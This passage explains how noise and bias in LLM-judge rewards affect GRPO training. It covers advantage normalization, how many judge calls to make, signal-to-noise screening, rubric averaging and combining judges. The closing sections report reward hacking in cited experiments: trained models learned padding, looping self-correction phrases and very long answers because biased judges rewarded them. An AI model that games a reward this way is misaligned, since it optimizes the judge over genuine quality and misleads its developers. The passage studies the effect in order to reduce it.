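Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In this invented group of four, the judge's errors are between 0.1 and 0.2:

| Rollout | True reward | Advantage from true rewards | Judge's score | Advantage from judge's scores |
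|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.7 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.4 | -0.22 |
| 3 | 0.4 | -0.45 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.2 | -1.34 | 0.1 | -1.53 |

The update now discourages rollout 2 and encourages rollout 3, although rollout 2 is better. If the judge had instead scored all four rollouts 0.2 too high, the error would not have affected the update, because μ would have risen by the same amount.

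Let s² be the variance of the true rewards within a group and j² the judge's sampling variance. If the reward is the average of m calls, and the errors are independent and zero on average, the correlation between observed and true rewards is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2 + j^2/m}}$$

The square of this correlation is the reliability of an m-call average within the group, so the Spearman-Brown formula applies here too.

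Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive how often the advantage has the right sign. For a rollout one standard deviation from the group mean, in a group of G rollouts with normally distributed errors, the probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SNR is the ratio of the two variances, s²/(j²/m). The next table uses s² = j² = 0.04 and groups of eight. Its last column applies the same reasoning to a rollout half a standard deviation from the mean.

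| Calls per rollout | Correlation with true reward | Right sign, one standard deviation away | Right sign, half a standard deviation away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 86% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 93% | 78% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 98% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.94 | 99.9% | 93% |

### When the rollouts are equally good

If all the rollouts in a group are equally good, s² is zero and every difference in reward is noise. Dividing by σ then gives the advantages a standard deviation of 1, whether the judge's scores vary by 0.2 or by 0.002.

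Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, and the judge prints "Yes" for each with probability 0.98. At least one rollout gets a "No" in 15% of such groups. If exactly one does, its advantage is -2.65, and the other seven get 0.38 each.

Averaging more verdicts makes this happen more often. With three calls per rollout, 38% of these groups contain at least one "No". A single "No" gives its rollout a reward of 0.67 instead of 1, but the advantage is still -2.65, because the division cancels the smaller gap. A majority vote over the three calls leaves a false "No" in only 0.9% of the groups. Averaging is still more useful when the rollouts really differ in how convincing they are.

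An unreadable verdict can have the same effect. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about scientific documents, and gave a reward of zero whenever software couldn't parse the judge's output. If one of eight answers gets a zero this way and the other seven score 0.7, its advantage is again -2.65. Calling the judge again would avoid this.

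When the rollouts in a group are equally good, noise in their scores makes each update less precise, but it favors no particular direction, so its effects tend to cancel over many groups. Without the division by σ, the advantages in these groups would be only as large as the noise, and more judge calls would shrink them.

The division is useful when the training data mixes several kinds of reward. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that Thomson Reuters built from open-weight Qwen models. Their training method keeps the division because rewards with a large variance would otherwise dominate the updates.

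A group of equally bad rollouts causes a further problem, since some of them still get positive advantages. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, prevent the baseline from falling below a minimum reward for a correct answer:

$$b = \max(R_{min},\ \mu)$$

An answer that scores below $R_{min}$ can then never get a positive advantage. If the judge is noisy, however, a wrong answer can still score above $R_{min}$ by chance. If $R_{min}$ is 0.5 and the judge gives a wrong answer 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a single call scores it above $R_{min}$ 31% of the time. Averaging four calls lowers this to 16%.

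### More judge calls or more rollouts

A developer can spend extra compute on more judge calls per rollout or on more rollouts. If generating a rollout and training on it takes $c_r$ compute and each judge call takes $c_j$, a compute budget $C$ allows $C/(c_r + m c_j)$ rollouts with $m$ judge calls each.

Assume that training uses $R_i - \mu$ without dividing by σ. The random variation in the average update is roughly proportional to the variance of the observed rewards divided by the number of rollouts:

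$$\frac{(s^2 + j^2/m)(c_r + m c_j)}{C}$$

The true variance s² is in this expression because a small sample of rollouts gives an imprecise update even when every reward is exact. Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on m. The term $s^2 c_j m$ grows with the number of calls, and $j^2 c_r/m$ shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{j^2}{s^2} \cdot \frac{c_r}{c_j}}$$

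For a rollout that costs as much as 4,000 generated tokens, the formula gives these numbers of calls:

| Cost of one judge call, in tokens | j² = s²/4 | j² = s² | j² = 4s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 16,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Values below 1 mean that the developer should make a single call. Fewer calls per rollout are therefore better when traces are long, because the same tokens could generate more rollouts. If s² = j² and a judge call uses 4,000 tokens, four calls per rollout take 56% more compute than one to produce equally precise updates. If the call uses 1,000 tokens instead, two calls are best, but they take only 10% less compute than one.

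Since the number of calls must be a whole number, a second judge call is worthwhile when $(j^2/s^2)(c_r/c_j)$ is greater than 2. The noise in Yagubyan's judges was 0.60 points. If the true scores of the rollouts to a prompt had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, $j^2/s^2$ would be 1.44, and a second call would be worthwhile once a rollout took about 1.4 times as much compute as a judge call.

The formula requires errors to be independent from call to call, but Zheng and colleagues found that some errors repeat exactly. They made 55 versions of each of 60 group travel plans, changing the wording, order or formatting but not the content. At temperature zero, Gemini-3-Flash gave each unchanged plan the same score in all five repeats. Across the versions of a plan, however, its scores had an average variance as high as 1.72 on a ten-point scale for some types of plan.

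A developer who only reran this judge would conclude that j² was zero, even though two equally good rollouts with different wording could get quite different scores. If such fixed errors have variance o² within a group and are unrelated to quality, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true reward can't exceed $\sqrt{s^2/(s^2+o^2)}$, no matter how many calls are made. Only more rollouts can average out these errors, so o² is added to s² in the formula, which lowers m*.

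Dividing by σ causes a different problem. Some prompts produce rollouts of nearly equal quality, and the division gives the noise in their scores the same weight as real differences on other prompts. Extra calls reduce that noise only on prompts where the rollouts' true quality varies enough. If s² and j² were the same for every prompt, the division would mostly rescale the updates, and the formula would still be a good guide.

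The limit on judge calls may also be waiting time rather than tokens. Bhattarai and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts for each of 64 prompts and called the judge once per rollout, so each training step needed 2,048 calls. These calls took up most of the running time, even though 32 workers made them in parallel. Four calls per rollout would have required 8,192 calls per step.

Chen and colleagues score each completion once during training, whereas *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated sampling in its reward. One model writes the reasoning for a problem, and a second, frozen model then tries to solve the problem K times with that reasoning and K times without it. Half of the reward is the difference between the two success rates, multiplied by a quality score for the reasoning. The other half is the verifier's score for the final answer.

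Averaging over K attempts reduces the noise in each success rate. But the whole group shares the same success rate without reasoning, and an error in that rate doesn't cancel because the quality scores differ. If the rate is estimated 0.2 too low, the reward rises by 0.09 for reasoning with a quality score of 0.9 and by 0.05 for reasoning with a score of 0.5.

None of the training comparisons discussed here varies how many times one judge is called per rollout. The formula for m* is therefore a prediction from a simple model, and a developer should test it in a small training run before relying on it.

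### Screening a judge before training

Chen and colleagues check in advance whether a judge can distinguish between rollouts to the same prompt:

1. They take a fixed set of prompts with several completions each, and score every completion J times under identical settings.
2. They average the variance of the J scores over all completions, which estimates j².
3. They calculate how much the scores within a group vary when each completion has only one score, as in training. This variance contains both the real differences and the noise, s² + j².
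4. They calculate the signal-to-noise ratio from the two:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + j^2}{j^2} - 1} = \frac{s}{j}$$

This is a ratio of standard deviations, so it is the square root of the ratio that Zheng and colleagues use. If single scores within groups have a variance of 0.05, and the judge's noise accounts for 0.04 of it, the SNR is 0.5 and the correlation between one score and the judge's own average is only 0.45. The scores would look varied enough to learn from, although four fifths of their variance is noise.

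Chen and colleagues report that the SNR predicted, though imperfectly, whether a reward would improve during training. They used it to compare judge models, prompts, levels of reasoning effort and numbers of criteria per call. They settled on full reasoning for only the most difficult judgments and smaller judges for simpler tasks.

Chen and colleagues reject set-ups with a low signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) but don't try to maximize it, since it doesn't measure whether the judge is right. A judge that scored answers purely by length would have almost no noise and a very high SNR. They therefore also compare the judge's scores with subject experts' views.

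Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test of repeatability in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. Their judge, GPT-OSS-20B, reads a mathematical solution, decides whether it satisfies each item on a rubric, and names the step each item concerns. The judge scored each of ten solutions ten times. Its verdicts on the rubric items agreed at a rate of 0.983, and its choices of step at 0.997.

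If two calls to the judge disagree on 1.7% of verdicts, a vote over many calls would change at most about 1.7% of them. Human annotators disagreed with the same judge on 10.7% of 664 rubric items, so voting would leave most of these disagreements in place. However, the estimate comes from only ten solutions.

High agreement also doesn't rule out a noisy training signal. Xie and colleagues normalize each step's rubric scores across rollouts by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the spread. If all the rollouts satisfy an item and the judge misses it in one of them, that error can produce a full-sized advantage for the step. Subtracting the mean removes errors that the rollouts share but leaves most of the independent ones, which average out only over many updates, not during normalization as Xie and colleagues suggest.

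Their method limits how far rubric noise can spread by calculating one advantage from the correctness of the final answer and a separate one from the rubric, so errors in the rubric don't affect μ and σ for correctness. Merging the two rewards lowered average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 72.53% to 72.06%, which is too small a difference to prove much.

### Averaging over rubric criteria

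A rubric can reduce noise within a single judge call, because the reward combines several scores. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if each criterion's score has an independent error with variance τ², the error of the weighted average has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{eff}}, \qquad M_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion k. Five criteria with equal weights have an $M_{eff}$ of 5. With weights of 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10, it falls to 3.8.

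Bhattarai and colleagues point out that correlated errors don't average out like this. Correlation seems likely in their set-up, because the judge scores all 5 to 10 criteria in one reply. If it misreads a passage, it may mark the answer down on several criteria at once. Correlation limits the gain from averaging criteria in the same way as it does for votes. For M equally weighted criteria with a correlation $\rho_n$ between the errors on any two, the noise variance of the average is τ² times $\rho_n + (1-\rho_n)/M$. With five criteria and a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the noise variance by 40%, compared with 80% if the errors were independent.

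Averaging criteria also shrinks the real differences between rollouts. If their true scores on any two criteria have a correlation of $\rho_s$, the same factor applies to s² with $\rho_s$ in place of $\rho_n$. Averaging therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio only if $\rho_s$ is greater than $\rho_n$. With five criteria, $\rho_s$ = 0.5 and independent errors, the ratio of the variances triples. If the true scores are also independent, the ratio doesn't change. With $\rho_s$ = 0.2 and $\rho_n$ = 0.5, the ratio falls by 40%, but a rubric may still be worth using because it covers more of what makes an answer good.

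Zheng and colleagues' experiments also show that rubrics don't always make scores steadier. For travel plans that had to satisfy eight people, a rubric reduced the variance that rewording produced in Gemini-3-Flash's overall scores from 1.57 to 0.82. For plans involving two people, the rubric raised the variance from 0.45 to 0.70.

Fixing the weights in advance helped with the larger groups. In another format, the judge estimated each person's satisfaction and chose how much weight to give each person. Keeping its satisfaction scores but weighting everyone equally reduced the variance for eight people from 0.96 to 0.72. Changes in the weights don't affect the total if everyone is equally satisfied, but they do when some people are much happier with the plan than others.

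### Combining different judges

Repeated calls to one judge repeat its systematic errors, which is a reason to average several judges instead. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026; not the DeepSeek-GRM team) tested this in training in *Judging the Judges*, and a plain average gave disappointing results.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with GRPO on medical questions, using the same rubrics with each of five judges, and tested on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The choice of judge made a large difference to the scores, which rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339 after.

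Two changes to the plain average were meant to make better use of a pair of judges. The first weights each judge by its confidence. The software reads the probabilities of the ratings from 1 to 5 and calculates their mean and variance, and the judge's weight is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{Var}}$$

Suppose one judge's ratings have a mean of 4.6 and a variance of 0.3, and another's have a mean of 3.6 and a variance of 1.5. Their weights are 0.77 and 0.40, so the combined rating is 4.26 instead of the unweighted mean of 4.10.

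The second change masks rollouts on which the judges disagree. If their ratings of a rollout differ by more than a set threshold, the system replaces its reward with the average reward of the unmasked rollouts in the group. The rollout's advantage is then zero, so it has no direct effect on the update. On HealthBench, the threshold was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points.

| Training judges | Combination | HealthBench score |
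|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | One judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | One judge | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | One judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average with mask | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Confidence weighting | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Plain average with mask | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Confidence weighting with mask | 0.364 |

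Only two of the five combinations beat the best single judge. The mask seems to have helped the first pair a lot, but applying it to the second pair's plain average gave a lower score than either judge alone.

Other results suggest that chance in training affects scores considerably. On a 1,000-question subset of HealthBench, the first pair's plain average scored 0.314. A threshold that masked 5% of the rollouts raised the score to 0.330, but one that masked 2% lowered it to 0.273. It's hard to see why removing so few rollouts would lower the score that much. The published confidence intervals for HealthBench come from resampling the test questions, so they don't include the variation between training runs.

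Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold on that subset, which gives the combinations with a mask some advantage on the full benchmark. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they chose the threshold on separate questions and trained with five random seeds. Confidence weighting with the mask scored 0.412 on GPQA Diamond and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

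The confidence weights may not work for a reasoning judge. Liu and colleagues ran their judges with no reasoning or low effort, where the probabilities of the ratings can reflect the judge's uncertainty. After a long trace, the rating token's probabilities usually show little of that uncertainty, so a developer would have to estimate the variance from several traces, which takes several times the compute. The mask doesn't need token probabilities, but with one trace per judge it can't distinguish a lasting disagreement from one caused by sampling chance.

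### Does a steadier judge train a better model?

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both a judge's repeatability and the quality of the models trained with it. They trained two small Qwen models with GRPO, using two different judges and eight rollouts per prompt, and tested each resulting model on two medical or two scientific question sets. This gave 16 comparisons for each change in the judge's output format.

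Asking the judge for only a verdict gave the best agreement across five repeated calls. But the trained models were about equally good whether the judge gave only a verdict or wrote a critique first. In the published averages, models trained with verdict-only judging scored higher in eight comparisons, those trained with critique-first judging scored higher in seven, and one comparison was tied.

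The models scored highest in 12 of the 16 comparisons when the judge gave its verdict and then wrote a critique. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's bad critique can mislead it if the critique comes before the verdict. This may explain the advantage over writing the critique first, but it can't explain the advantage over giving a verdict alone, because a critique written after the verdict can't change it. Asking for a critique in the prompt may have affected the verdict, or the difference may be partly chance, since many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs.

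Zhang and colleagues replaced true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, this lowered the judge's accuracy in all four settings where they measured it. Models trained with the ratings nevertheless scored higher than those trained with true/false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons.

This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties. If eight rollouts get six scores of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, the rewards can't separate 15 of the 28 pairs. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. They were also more repeatable in seven of the eight, so the extra distinctions were probably not just noise.

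Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three larger models. One of these, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the trained models. If it shares errors with GPT-OSS-20B, some of the apparent improvement in GPT-OSS-120B's grades may reflect preferences the two models share.

### When noise slows learning and when errors redirect it

Suppose a model's concise answers have a true reward of 0.7 and its padded answers have a true reward of 0.6. A judge with independent errors of 0.2 will often score a padded answer above a concise one, but on average it will still score concise answers 0.1 higher. With 32 rollouts of each kind, this gap is twice its standard error. Averaging four judge calls per rollout gives the same ratio with only eight rollouts of each kind. The noise slows learning and increases the compute it needs, but it doesn't change which kind of answer training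 favours.

Suppose the judge also adds 0.15 to the score of every padded answer. The average gap becomes 0.05 in the wrong direction, so more rollouts or judge calls only train the model to pad more reliably.

A judge's yes/no verdicts can also push learning in the right direction even when some of them are wrong. Suppose approval gives a reward of 1 and rejection gives 0. If the judge approves wrong solutions with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b, the average reward is higher for correct solutions by 1 - a - b. For a judge that approves 44% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones, the difference is 0.46. This holds only if the error rates are the same for all kinds of solution. If the same judge approves 95% of wrong solutions written in a confident style, those solutions will receive a higher average reward than correct ones, which it approves 90% of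 the time.

Some errors that look random bias the reward systematically. When a long answer leads to a long trace, the judge is more likely to reach its token limit without giving a verdict. If the system then gives a reward of zero, it penalizes length even though no rubric calls for it. Noise also narrows the gap between the scores of a very good answer and a perfect one, because scores near the top of a scale can only err downwards.

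Xie and colleagues' results suggest that a highly repeatable judge can still reward the wrong behaviour. When they used its verdicts to give each solution a single reward, the average number of self-correction phrases per answer rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4. With step-by-step rewards from the same judge and rubrics, the average was 14.8. Under whole-solution rewards, answers that looped through repeated corrections were right 24.2% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the others. But the reward doesn't explain all of the looping, because the model looped in 56.8% of its answers before training and 48.1% after training on whole-solution rewards.

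Length caused a similar problem in Liu and colleagues' experiments. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the model's answers reached 4,000 characters, up from 4.2% before training. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, the trained model scored 0.208 on the HealthBench subset, below the untrained model's 0.266. With a much higher limit, it scored 0.322 on the full benchmark, above the untrained model's 0.257. The long answers therefore did contain useful material, but the model needed far more space to present it.

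With GPT-4o mini as the judge, adding a length penalty during training cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score on the subset rose from 0.296 to 0.314.
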